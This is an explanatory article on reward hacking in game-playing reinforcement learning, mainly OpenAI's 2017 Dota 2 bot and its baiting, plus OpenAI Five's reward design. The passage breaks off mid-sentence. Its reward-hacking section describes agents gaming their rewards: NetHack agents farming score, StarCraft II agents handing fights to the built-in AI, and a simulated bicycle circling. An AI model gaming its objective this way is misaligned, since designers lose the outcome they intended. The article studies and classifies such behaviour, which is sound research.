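# Reward hacking and unexpected strategies in multi-agent game-playing reinforcement learning

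## How game-playing agents learn, and what counts as reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. When researchers train such agents to play games against or alongside other agents, the agents often find strategies that nobody foresaw. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that in August 2017 OpenAI's newest bot for the battle game Dota 2 kept losing health at the start of its games, and its developers thought of going back to an older version. Then they noticed that the rest of its play was excellent and that the early losses were bait, which drew opposing bots into attacking too eagerly. Whether this was a fault, a hack or good play depends on how such a bot learns and what its developers wanted from it.

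### Observations, actions and rewards

An agent plays its game in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, which is the information about the game that its developers supply, and picks an action. The game then advances, and the agent receives a reward, which may well be zero. OpenAI later built a system called OpenAI Five for the full version of Dota 2, in which two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives the scale of that system's loop. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute match. Each observation holds about 16,000 values, such as the positions and health of the units in view, and at a typical step the agent chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions.

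An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps its observations to actions. In OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers that takes in the history of observations and outputs a probability for each action. These numbers start out random, so the agents wander aimlessly in the first games. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make actions more likely if they were followed by more reward than expected. The designers' intentions affect the policy only through how they build the game and through the reward function, the rule that gives the agent a number for what happens.

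An agent usually adds up rewards that arrive at different times as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and R₂ the one after. The discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Small changes in γ matter a good deal. OpenAI (2018) reported raising it from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five. At 7.5 decisions a second, a reward loses half its weight after 46 seconds under the first value and after five minutes under the second. A bot can learn to give up health now for a kill later only if the later reward, after discounting, outweighs the loss.

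### Opponents that learn too

From one agent's position, its opponents are part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this common simplification is correct when the opponents' policies are fixed and incorrect when every agent is changing at once. If an opponent's policy is fixed, the best response, meaning the strategy that does best against that opponent, doesn't change while the agent searches for it.

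Most of the famous game-playing agents had no such fixed target, because they learned through self-play, in which an agent's opponents are current or past copies of itself. Self-play needs no records of human games, and the opponent is always of about the right strength because it improves whenever the agent does. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents guarded against what OpenAI called "strategy collapse", because an agent that plays only against its latest version can lose the ability to beat strategies that version no longer uses.

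A drawback of self-play is that the task changes during training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the same strategy can lead to different results over time. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that favours rock does well while its copies favour scissors, but starts to lose as they drift towards paper, even though the rules and the reward haven't changed. Learning would naturally settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. But there is no general guarantee that agents learning separately will reach one. A strange habit seen halfway through training may therefore work well against the current opponents and later disappear. Self-play also limits what an agent practises, because it may meet only the situations that its copies produce.

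### Why designers add rewards, and what can go wrong

The designers of a game-playing agent usually just want it to win. A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss expresses this almost perfectly, but the signal is sparse. In Dota 2, the agent receives it once, after those 20,000 decisions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In some games, the agent never wins at all. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Its final goal is so hard to reach that an agent rewarded only for reaching it learns nothing.

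Self-play reduces this problem, because one of the copies wins every decisive game. OpenAI tried training its one-on-one Dota 2 bot on wins and losses alone. The bot learned about ten times more slowly and its progress partly stalled, but it reached the level of semi-professionals (70 on OpenAI's skill scale, against 90 for the best bot). Berner and colleagues ran a similar small test for the five-player game. The resulting policy consistently beat a hand-written bot, again after far more play than the normal reward required. Rewarding only wins and losses can therefore be enough, but it takes more computing than most developers want to use.

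Designers add shaped reward to the reward for winning. This is extra reward for intermediate events, such as gaining gold or killing an enemy, that experienced players regard as good signs. The agent then gets feedback every few seconds, but its objective also changes, because it maximises the total reward and has no reason to treat gold as only a means to winning. In NetHack, the usual substitute for a reward for winning is the game's own score. At a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of going deeper.

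*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, illustrates the problem with a small example. A cyclist starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point and the move into the goal earns 100, so the direct ride earns 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move between positions towards the goal, which raises the total for the direct ride to 106. But a step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 point each time it goes back and forth. Without discounting or a time limit, it earns more by never reaching the goal. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and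 did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell found is to charge for the way back. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For each move from a state s to the next state s′, the designer then adds the reward

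F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the designer gives the cyclist's four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, gives the goal a potential of 9 as well, and leaves γ at 1, a step forward from one position to the next still gains an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3. Going back and forth therefore lowers the total reward by 2, just as it did without shaping. Shaping adds 9 to every route to the goal, so the direct ride earns 106 instead of 97, and a ride with one detour earns 104 instead of 95.

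Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy because the added terms cancel. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so over a whole game only the terms for the starting and final states remain. The agent can't influence the first. If the designer sets the potential of every finished game to zero, the second vanishes, and shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount. (The cyclist example can end with a potential of 9 because it has a single goal and no discounting.) Klassen gives the proof in terms of single decisions. In any state s, shaping lowers the value of each available action by the same Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. Near-best policies also remain near-best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every possible environment.

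The guarantee is weaker with several learners. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. As Garrido-Merchán stresses, it may still change which equilibrium the agents reach, and a game can have good and bad ones. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a paper on training teams of agents to meet engineering specifications, notes that performance can go up or down depending on the scenario. The guarantee does not cover rewards for another agent's success. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. This changes the game, though the change may be just what a designer wants.

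In practice, developers often go without the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI Five's reward "loosely" on this method and wrote that the guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero in OpenAI Five keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing it, but would lose that reward under a potential that tracked gold in hand. Developers then have to watch what the agents do to see whether such a shaped reward does harm.

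### Reward hacking and its neighbours

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the title as another name for it and define it as behaviour that meets the objective as written without achieving what the designers intended, as when a student rewarded for good homework copies a classmate's. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Taken literally, this would include a brilliant move in Go that the programmers had never thought of. Designers of game-playing agents often hope for such surprises, so a definition based on the intended outcome suits games better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a mathematical version.

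An invented game helps distinguish four kinds of behaviour that are easy to confuse. Suppose a team wins capture the flag by carrying the other side's flag home, and the designers add a small shaped reward for picking up the flag.

A *reward exploit* uses a flaw in what the designers reward, using only ordinary moves. For example, an agent may pick up the flag, drop it and pick it up again until time runs out. An *environment exploit* gains reward through a bug or omission in the simulator or the software around it, as when an agent presses into a corner until the simulator throws it through the wall of the enemy base. An *unanticipated strategy* serves the intended goal within the rules, but in a way the designers did not foresee. For example, a team may leave its own flag unguarded, lure the attackers out and take theirs. A *blind spot* is a situation that a policy handles badly because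 it seldom or never came up in training. An agent whose opponents have always run, for instance, may ignore one that walks slowly up to the flag.

Two questions do most of the sorting. Does the behaviour serve the designers' goal, and is it within the rules they meant?

| Kind | Serves the designers' goal? | Within the rules they meant? | Effect on the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward exploit | No | Yes | Raises it |
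| Environment exploit | At most in the narrow sense of winning | No | Raises it |
| Unanticipated strategy | Yes | Yes | Raises it |
| Blind spot | No | Yes | Lowers it |

The last column distinguishes reward exploits from blind spots, which the two questions alone cannot do. Only the first two rows describe reward hacking. The word "meant" matters in the second question because the agent that goes through the wall breaks no rule that the software enforces.

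Dharna and colleagues also separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, but they call the distinction "fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together specify the task. Designers can often fix the same flaw by changing either one. In the flag game, they could delete the reward for picking up the flag or let each player pick it up only once. Dharna and colleagues describe a real case from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which agents learned to walk out of the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The collection lists the case under environments because the developers repaired the area's boundary, but it would have gone under rewards if they had penalised the agents for leaving instead.

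Sorting by repair makes the label for an agent's behavior depend on what its developers did afterwards. Asking which rules the designers meant avoids this problem, but it relies on the designers' account, and they may not have thought about a rule until an agent breaks it. Asking about the goal is also difficult, because in self-play, whether a move helps to win depends on the opponent at that point in training. Giving up health is a mistake against a patient opponent but may be good play against a rash one, and the opening seconds of a game look the same in both cases.

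## The Dota 2 one-on-one bot that baited its opponents

The bot that kept losing health in August 2017 played a one-on-one version of Dota 2, which normally has five players on each side. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and the two heroes meet on a single path, or lane, between their bases. At regular intervals, each base sends a group of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, down the lane, where the two groups fight. A hero earns gold from an enemy creep only by landing the killing blow, called the last hit. Players spend gold on items, some of which restore health or make the hero faster. Towers along the lane shoot at enemies that come close.

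GosuGamers (2017) printed the rules of a professional one-on-one tournament from March 2017. Both players had to use the hero Shadow Fiend, and the winner was the first to kill the opponent twice or destroy one tower, so a single death put a player halfway to losing. A player who loses health early has to retreat or use healing items while the opponent collects last hits. OpenAI's bot also played Shadow Fiend, under what OpenAI called standard tournament rules. The hero's main weapon is the raze, a burst of damage at a fixed distance in front of him, so using it well requires judging distance well.

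### How OpenAI trained the bot

The bot learned through self-play, and OpenAI rewarded it for winning and for simpler signs of progress such as health and last hits. In 2018 OpenAI mentioned that kills had earned reward too. It didn't publish the weights for these rewards, though it later did so for OpenAI Five, so outsiders can't calculate how much reward the bot gave up when it lost health early.

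OpenAI wrote a list of a few dozen item builds, or sets of items to buy, and trained the bot only with builds from that list. It also separately trained the bot in creep blocking, in which a player walks in front of his own creeps during the first seconds of the game to slow them down, so that the fight takes place closer to his own tower.

According to Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a podcast interview with Greg Brockman and Szymon Sidor of OpenAI, Brockman first trained a network to copy creep blocking from records of human games, and a colleague then improved it with reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's announcement of the bot, *Dota 2* (2017), which states that it used no imitation learning. According to the interview, a later two-against-two version learned to creep block without any special reward, after a team member left it training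 while on holiday.

### A bot that looked broken

OpenAI brought the bot to The International, the game's annual championship, in Seattle. On Monday 7 August it won eight of nine games against three strong players. Its only loss, to the professional Pajkatt, led the team to change the running experiment overnight, and training resumed at 11 on Tuesday morning.

At about one o'clock on Wednesday, the team tried out the newest version. Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, was due at four. In the first wave of creeps, the bot took a lot of avoidable damage. OpenAI's semi-professional tester, rated above about 99.99% of players, said the bot was completely broken, and Brockman feared the overnight changes had introduced a bug. To show how easy the bot was to punish, the tester ran in for the kill and lost. According to Brockman, the tester lost five games this way before he found a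 way to counter it.

OpenAI concluded that the bot had learned in self-play to bait its opponents. Nobody on the team had seen this before, and Sidor said the bot had no explicit incentive to do it. He explained that the right response was to wait, because the bot had already put itself at a disadvantage. Brockman said baiting was evidently a good strategy against the bots in training but a bad one against a really good player.

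In response, one engineer joined two bots together, so that Monday's bot, which had a sound opening, played the first wave and the new bot then took over. He finished twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived. Sidor stood next to Arteezy and watched the clock, ready to distract him if the handover went wrong. Meanwhile, the team kept training the new bot. They had debated going back to an older experiment, but someone argued that the new bot just needed more time, because the bots would learn to counter the bait and it would stop working. Three hours later, the tester thought the problem was gone. Arteezy lost all ten games, three to the joined bot and the rest to the retrained one.

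The bait therefore fooled other bots and one semi-professional tester. Neither OpenAI's post nor the interview mentions a professional who fell for it. Arteezy had little chance to, because Monday's bot played the opening of his first three games and the tester had approved the version he met afterwards. Less precise versions of the story may come from what Brockman said on stage that Friday. Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players* quotes him saying the bot had "learned to exploit other people who bait", although it had learned this by playing copies of itself rather than people.

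The bot could learn to bait opponents without any idea of what they think, because in games where it lost health early, its opponents tended to attack and it tended to win the fight. Sidor said that the bot only seemed to be playing with people's emotions. Ewbank, in *The Curious World of Machine Learning*, correctly names a human tester as the victim, but writes as if the bot had acted stupid to make its opponent think it unskilled.

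### Why baiting can appear and then disappear

An invented game with two choices for each player helps explain how self-play can produce baiting and then eliminate it. The first player either baits, by taking damage on purpose, or plays safe. The second player either attacks or holds back. The table gives the first player's payoffs. The second player's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

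| First player | Second player attacks | Second player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Baits | 2 | −1 |
| Plays safe | −1 | 0 |

A player who baits an attacker wins the fight and scores 2. Against an opponent who plays safe, baiting wastes health and scores −1, while attacking gains a little ground and scores 1.

Suppose the first player always plays safe and the second always holds back. The second player does better by attacking, which gains 1 instead of 0. The first player's best response is then to bait, which gains 2 instead of losing 1. Now the second player does better by holding back, which gains 1 instead of losing 2. But baiting a player who holds back loses 1, while playing safe loses nothing, so the first player goes back to playing safe and the cycle starts again.

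No pair of fixed choices is stable, but a mixture is. Let p be the probability that the first player baits. If the second player attacks, the first earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. If the second player holds back, the first earns −p. The second player has no reason to prefer either choice when these are equal:

3p − 1 = −p, so p = 1/4.

If the second player attacks with probability q, baiting earns the first player 3q − 1 and playing safe earns −q, which are equal at q = 1/4. At the Nash equilibrium, the first player baits one time in four and the second attacks one time in four. The first player then loses a quarter of a point per game on average, but always playing safe would lose a full point per game against an opponent who had learned to expect it. If two copies of one bot take each role equally often, neither has an overall advantage.

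Bots in training may be far from this equilibrium. A hero low on health is usually easy to kill, so OpenAI's bots had probably learned to attack one whenever they could. In the invented game, if the second player attacks 60% of the time, baiting gains 0.8 on average and playing safe loses 0.6, so training makes baiting more common. Once the first player baits more than a quarter of the time, the second player does better on average by holding back than by attacking, so attacks become rarer. If the attack rate falls to 10%, baiting loses 0.7 on average and playing safe loses 0.1, so baiting declines.

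Ewbank argues that OpenAI saw the baiting only because it paused training at a particular moment. The example supports his point about timing, but training continued while the team tested a copy of the bot.

In the example, when baiting becomes rare, attacking becomes worthwhile again, and baiting should then return. OpenAI described only one rise and fall, with no repeated cycle. One reason may be that it described only a few days of training. Another is that the real game offers more than two choices. A bot can learn to attack only when the opponent is truly weak, or to attack briefly and pull out in time. If such a response beats the bait and loses nothing against safe play, baiting should not return.

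### Players who found the bot's weaknesses

Two days before the team discovered the baiting, a human had used the same trick on the bot. In the game he won, Pajkatt bought a magic wand early. A wand gains a charge whenever a visible enemy nearby uses an ability, and its owner can use all the charges at once to heal. Dota Coach's *Magic Wand* gives the current value as 15 points of health per charge. Pajkatt built up charges, lured the bot into a fight and then healed. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never encountered an early wand because OpenAI's list of builds didn't include one.

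The developers had created this blind spot themselves, and Sidor called it a small bug in their setup. Human players knew the item well. GosuGamers reported that 17 wand charges decided a fight between Arteezy and another professional, Miracle-, in the first match of the March tournament. Those charges restore 255 points of health, at 15 points each. OpenAI added the build to its list, so the bots sometimes bought an early wand in training and sometimes faced one. This change may have contributed to the baiting, which appeared within two days, because an item that restores health makes early damage less harmful. But OpenAI did not draw this connection, and the timing is only weak evidence for it.

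OpenAI also set up about 50 computers at The International and let visitors try to beat the bot by any means. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

- **Creep pulling.** A player ran up to the bot's creeps as soon as they appeared and got them to give chase. After several waves, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower gradually fell.
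- **Early speed.** Two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, gave a player a big advantage in speed at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then needed only one more.
- **Early razes.** Several highly rated players killed the bot at the start of the game by hitting it with three to five razes in quick succession.

Dot Esports reported that non-professionals worked out the bot's weaknesses and won all 50 prizes offered for beating it. One winner, quoted by htxt (2017), said the general strategy was to take the first tower.

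Creep pulling is a clear blind spot, because copies of the bot had little reason to lead creeps around the map. The speed items probably exposed another, as the wand did. The early razes are a borderline case. OpenAI listed them with the other exploits and expected a similar fix to work, but landing several razes in a row is also very good play, so the bot may have been outplayed. One player also tried to distract the bot with his courier, the animal that carries items to a hero, but it didn't work.

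PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* reported that players beat the bot "fairly handily" once they knew its tactics. This may be true of players who used exploits, but beating the bot in ordinary play was much harder. In November, Brockman and Sidor knew of one professional who won 20 to 30% of his games after hundreds of attempts. Sidor said the player did this by becoming about as good as the bot at its own style of play.

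OpenAI had seen blind spots in its agents before. In early 2017 it trained an agent on a small exercise in which a hero on a circular island had to kill another without dying. Peng (2018), in *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*, reports that humans evaded the agent by moving in ways it hadn't seen in training. The team then made heroes randomly faster, slower or briefly unable to walk, and the agent began to beat people. When a tester later kept beating the one-on-one bot, adding more of this randomness again reversed the results. But changing a hero's speed at random doesn't produce an opponent who leads a crowd of creeps around the map. OpenAI (2019) later wrote that it had known clever strategies could beat the bot. It expected the five-player game, which Sidor called "one giant exploit", to be harder in this respect because surprising the other team is a normal part of it.

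### Tricks that people learned from the bot

On Thursday 10 August, Sumail, whom OpenAI considered the best one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to the bot. He pointed out that it had learned to cast razes from where its opponent couldn't see it, which the developers had missed. A wand gains no charge when an unseen enemy uses an ability, so hidden razes deny the opponent healing.

OpenAI's team had not known this rule. The Dota 2 Wiki lists it among the developers' changes to the item, so it was part of the game's design, and the hidden razes were an unanticipated strategy rather than an exploit of a bug in the environment. The bot may have learned to hide its razes in only a few days, since doing so denies charges only to an opponent with a wand, and early wands had entered its training that same week.

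The tester also learned a manoeuvre that the bot always used on him, which was to force the opponent away from his tower, heal and then go in for the kill. He tried it while losing a game to Arteezy, and it worked. Arteezy remembered only one player, Paparazi, ever using it against him, and only once.

### Whether baiting was reward hacking

The hidden razes are easy to classify because they help against any opponent who carries a wand. Baiting is harder to classify because the answer depends on which opponents matter.

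One could argue that the baiting was reward hacking. OpenAI wanted the bot to beat the best human players, but training rewarded it for beating copies of itself. Baiting did well by that measure but was, in Brockman's judgement, a bad way to play against the best humans. This fits the definition that Krakovna and colleagues give. The team also treated the baiting as a fault and worked hard to keep it out of the match with Arteezy. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* distinguishes standard reward hacking from cases in which a model games its task although the reward is correctly specified. This suggests a variant of the argument, in which the flaw would lie in the opponents, who attacked too eagerly.

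The case against calling the baiting reward hacking is stronger. Baiting won games within the rules, and OpenAI wanted the bot to win games. If anything, the bot gave up some of its shaped reward for health to win a fight later, rather than collecting shaped reward at the expense of winning. Deception is also part of Dota 2. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that players must learn to trick and deceive, and Pajkatt's win over the bot was fair even though he had baited it. A strategy isn't reward hacking just because a better opponent could punish it, since that would include every unsound attack by a half-trained chess program.

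Baiting is therefore best described as an unanticipated strategy with a weakness. It helped the bot win against the opponents it had met, but it failed against patient ones, which were too rare in training at that point to make baiting a losing strategy. It would have been reward hacking if the bot had kept baiting to collect the reward for kills while losing its games. That is hard to do in the one-on-one format, because two kills end the game, but in the five-player game a team can keep collecting kills for half an hour and still lose.

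## OpenAI Five and the rewards that shaped its team play

Agents have many more ways to collect reward without winning in the five-player game than in the one-on-one format. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. A separate copy of the same neural network controls each of a team's five heroes. The copies receive almost the same information and cannot send each other messages. Hand-written scripts steer the courier and choose which items the heroes buy. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It lost two games against professionals at The International in August 2018, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

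### What each event was worth

OpenAI's team chose what to reward at the start of the project, using its knowledge of Dota 2, and later made only small changes. Berner and colleagues list all the reward weights, and the main ones are below.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
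| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero concerned |
| Landing a last hit | −0.16 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
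| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 either way | The hero concerned |

OpenAI penalized last hits and kills, although both are good play, because they also bring gold and experience. The function rewards those separately, and OpenAI thought the total was too high without a deduction. After the deduction, a last hit is still worth about 0.4. If a kill brought 300 gold and 300 experience, the hero would earn 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, minus the 0.6 penalty, for a total of 1.8.

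In practice, destroying a barracks gives each hero a smaller reward than winning, even though its base reward is 6 and the reward for a win is 5. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. A barracks that falls after 20 minutes therefore gives each hero 6 × 0.36 = 2.16, and one that falls after 40 minutes gives 0.78, while a win always gives 5. OpenAI made this correction because heroes become so powerful that the last part of a game produces far more gold, experience and damage than the first, and the agents would otherwise have learned mainly from the end.

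Even so, many small rewards can add up to more than the reward for a win. OpenAI worried about this after its first defeat at The International. Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register (*Game over, machines*, 2018) that the team had lowered the intermediate rewards in the hope that the bots would concentrate on winning. The bots lost again the next day, though one day was too short to test the change. Berner and colleagues later wrote that people under time pressure are not the best at choosing training settings.

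OpenAI also subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. Without this step, two teams of copies of the agent could both do well by leaving each other alone and gathering gold. In June 2018 OpenAI said it wanted to stop the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both sides gain. With the subtraction, if all ten heroes gain 100 gold, each earns 0.6 and has 0.6 subtracted. When an enemy hero dies and loses 1, its team's average falls by 0.2, so each opponent's reward rises by 0.2. The subtraction removes the reward for a truce, but a team that gathers more gold than its opponents is still rewarded for it, whether or not it wins.

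### Team spirit

If each hero kept only its own rewards, it would have little reason to help a teammate. If the heroes shared everything, each one's reward would depend mostly on what the other four did, which would make it hard to learn from. OpenAI moved gradually from mostly separate to fully shared rewards with a setting it called team spirit, written τ (tau). If hero i earns ρᵢ by itself and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

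rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0, so the team average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 0.8, that hero receives 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 and each teammate receives 0.16. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The five rewards always add up to 1.

Sharing does not change rewards that every hero on the team already receives, such as the one for a tower. Raising τ therefore reduces the weight of a hero's own gold in its reward without changing the weight of towers, which shifts each agent's incentives towards the team's objectives.

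OpenAI raised the team spirit setting, τ, from 0.3 to 1 during the main run. In small experiments on early training, agents with no team spirit learned fastest at first, but those with values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected full reward sharing to be best late in training, because their actual goal was the whole team's success. The Dota commentator Blitz said in 2018 that the bots felt like "five selfless players".

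### Why early damage costs little

The reward for health does not treat every point of health alike. For a hero with a fraction x of its full health, the function sets the value at

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2,

which runs from 0 for a dead hero to 1 for a healthy one. The hero gains or loses twice the change in this value. At full health the value is 1 and at 60% it is 0.787, so a fall from full health to 60% costs about 0.43. At 40% the value is 0.635, so a fall from there to zero costs about 1.27, and the death itself costs another 1. Both falls take away 40% of the hero's health, but the second costs three times as much even before the penalty for dying.

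A hero therefore loses little reward for early damage. Dropping from full health to 60% loses it about as much reward as one last hit earns, and it regains nearly all of that if it heals soon afterwards. Under such a function, a bait like the 2017 bot's would sacrifice very little reward, but OpenAI never published that bot's weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this helped to produce the baiting. OpenAI set the health function for OpenAI Five once and never tuned it.

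Because healing restores the reward lost to damage, this part of the reward behaves much like potential-based shaping, although the reward function as a whole lacks that method's guarantee.

### Five heroes in one lane

Three lanes connect the two bases, and human teams usually spread out across them. At one stage of OpenAI's work, its agents tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came. According to Berner and colleagues, this brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team missed the gold and experience available in the other lanes.

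The agents earned less reward than they could have, so they were not exploiting it. They were stuck at a local optimum, a policy that small changes make worse even though a very different policy would do better. A hero that went off alone would probably have lost fights long before it learned to profit from an empty lane.

OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to one or more lanes in training games. Until a randomly chosen time in the game, a hero lost 0.15 in reward for every second it spent elsewhere. Before the reduction for time, one minute in the wrong lane cost 9, more than the reward for winning. The assignments made little difference when OpenAI compared training with and without them, and Berner and colleagues concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary. It may still have helped the earlier agents that had the problem, because OpenAI had changed much else in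 the system by the final version.

The finished OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and human opponents found its attacks with all five heroes hard to stop. In an April 2019 question session on Reddit, team member FakePsyho said that OpenAI Five underestimated how well this attack would work against people. It had only played against itself, and its copies were as well coordinated in defence as it was in attack.

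A simplification of the game had also encouraged constant attacking. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas in the normal game a team shared one courier that could be killed. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) traces the bots' high-pressure style to these extra couriers, which kept bringing healing items so that wounded heroes never had to break off an attack. Constant attacking was good play in the simplified game, but many observers felt they weren't watching real Dota. OpenAI switched to a single courier a few days before The International, but did not think the change caused the two defeats.

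### More wins for the same reward

The clearest sign that the shaped reward and winning could diverge came from an accident. Early in the project, OpenAI tried choosing a random level of team spirit for each game and telling the agents the level. It soon dropped the idea, but its methods for changing a network without restarting training couldn't easily remove the part that had received this information. That part became 128 adjustable numbers that no longer depended on anything in the game.

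While debugging a failed change, a team member found that setting these 128 numbers to zero made the agents win about 55% of games instead of half. Their shaped reward stayed about the same, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had never found the improvement. Changing the numbers in other random directions always made the agents worse, and nobody at OpenAI could explain why zero was special.

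Under the published reward weights, training could easily miss such a gain. A win gives each hero 5, and a defeat gives −5 once the enemies' average is subtracted. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 55% therefore adds 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 per game, hardly more than the reward for a single early last hit. A slight loss of gold elsewhere could cancel it. Two policies can thus earn almost the same reward and win at different rates. This was not reward hacking, since the agents had not given up wins to collect more reward.

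An outright error in the reward could also persist for some time. In June 2018 OpenAI reported that the code for the version that beat amateur teams had contained a bug heavily penalising heroes for reaching level 25. Probably few of its games lasted long enough for the bug to matter much.

Rewarding only victory would remove the gap between the reward and the goal, but learning would be much slower. In a small test of this in the five-player game, the agents reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scores 0 and a difference of about 8.3 points means the better side wins 80% of games. A hand-written bot scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254. For this test, OpenAI had to set the discount factor so that rewards counted over about an hour of play instead of three minutes. The agents played the opening less effectively than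 those with shaped reward, but learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The test stopped well short of professional strength, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have reached that level.

### A dropped sword and a costly revival

Some of OpenAI's changes made the agents earn less reward and win less often. After the match with OG, the team trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final rules and code. Rerun eventually won more than 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. But in one attempt, its skill and reward per game began to fall as the agents started using Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon that drops to the ground when its owner dies and can be picked up by anyone. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without the weapon, the agents kept improving.

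OpenAI Five had learned to use the same weapon without this trouble. Berner and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. In the original run, OpenAI introduced the weapon after raising team spirit to 1, whereas Rerun had it from the start, when each hero still kept most of its own reward. A weapon that changes hands may make a hero's reward vary more from game to game, which would make it harder for the network to estimate how much reward is still to come. Training relies on that estimate to judge whether an action turned out well. This is a hypothesis, because OpenAI didn't test the weapon separately at different levels of team spirit.

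Buyback caused a different problem. A player whose hero has died can pay gold to revive it immediately. A script made this decision until December 2018, when OpenAI handed it over to the network. The team first tried making the change in all training games at once, but the network used buyback worse than the script had. Because both sides in self-play now misused it, the agents adapted their whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks, and their skill dropped significantly. OpenAI then introduced the change gradually, raising the share of training games that used it from none to all. If the agents' rating fell along the way, the team went back and tried again more slowly.

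Against OG, OpenAI Five bought heroes back early in the game, when human teams usually save their gold. Player.One reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI was not surprised, because AI tends to favour short-term gains. The reward function may also have contributed. A hero keeps the reward for its gold after spending it, so a buyback does not directly reduce the reward and hurts only by limiting what the hero can buy later. The researcher Alex Irpan thought early buybacks might be a good idea that professionals had overlooked, or might just be strange play by a bot that wins anyway. OpenAI Five's two wins against OG are too few to tell which.

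The remaining scripts also had odd effects. In August 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that the bots dropped wards, items that reveal part of the map, in whatever direction they were walking. One output of the network controlled both movement and ward placement, and OpenAI guessed that it had specialised in movement. The team split the output in two. By April 2019, players had noticed the bots placing four wards on one spot. In the Reddit session, OpenAI's team explained that a script bought the wards, and suggested that the heroes were getting rid of them to make room for better items. None of the published rewards is for placing wards, so the heroes did not earn reward directly by placing them.

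### Practice against older versions and unusual games

The weaknesses of the 2017 bot had shown how badly self-play can prepare an agent for people. For the 20% of training games that OpenAI Five played against older versions of itself, OpenAI chose the opponents by how much trouble they still caused. Every old version i has a score qᵢ, and training picks it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. If the current agent beats it, the score falls by

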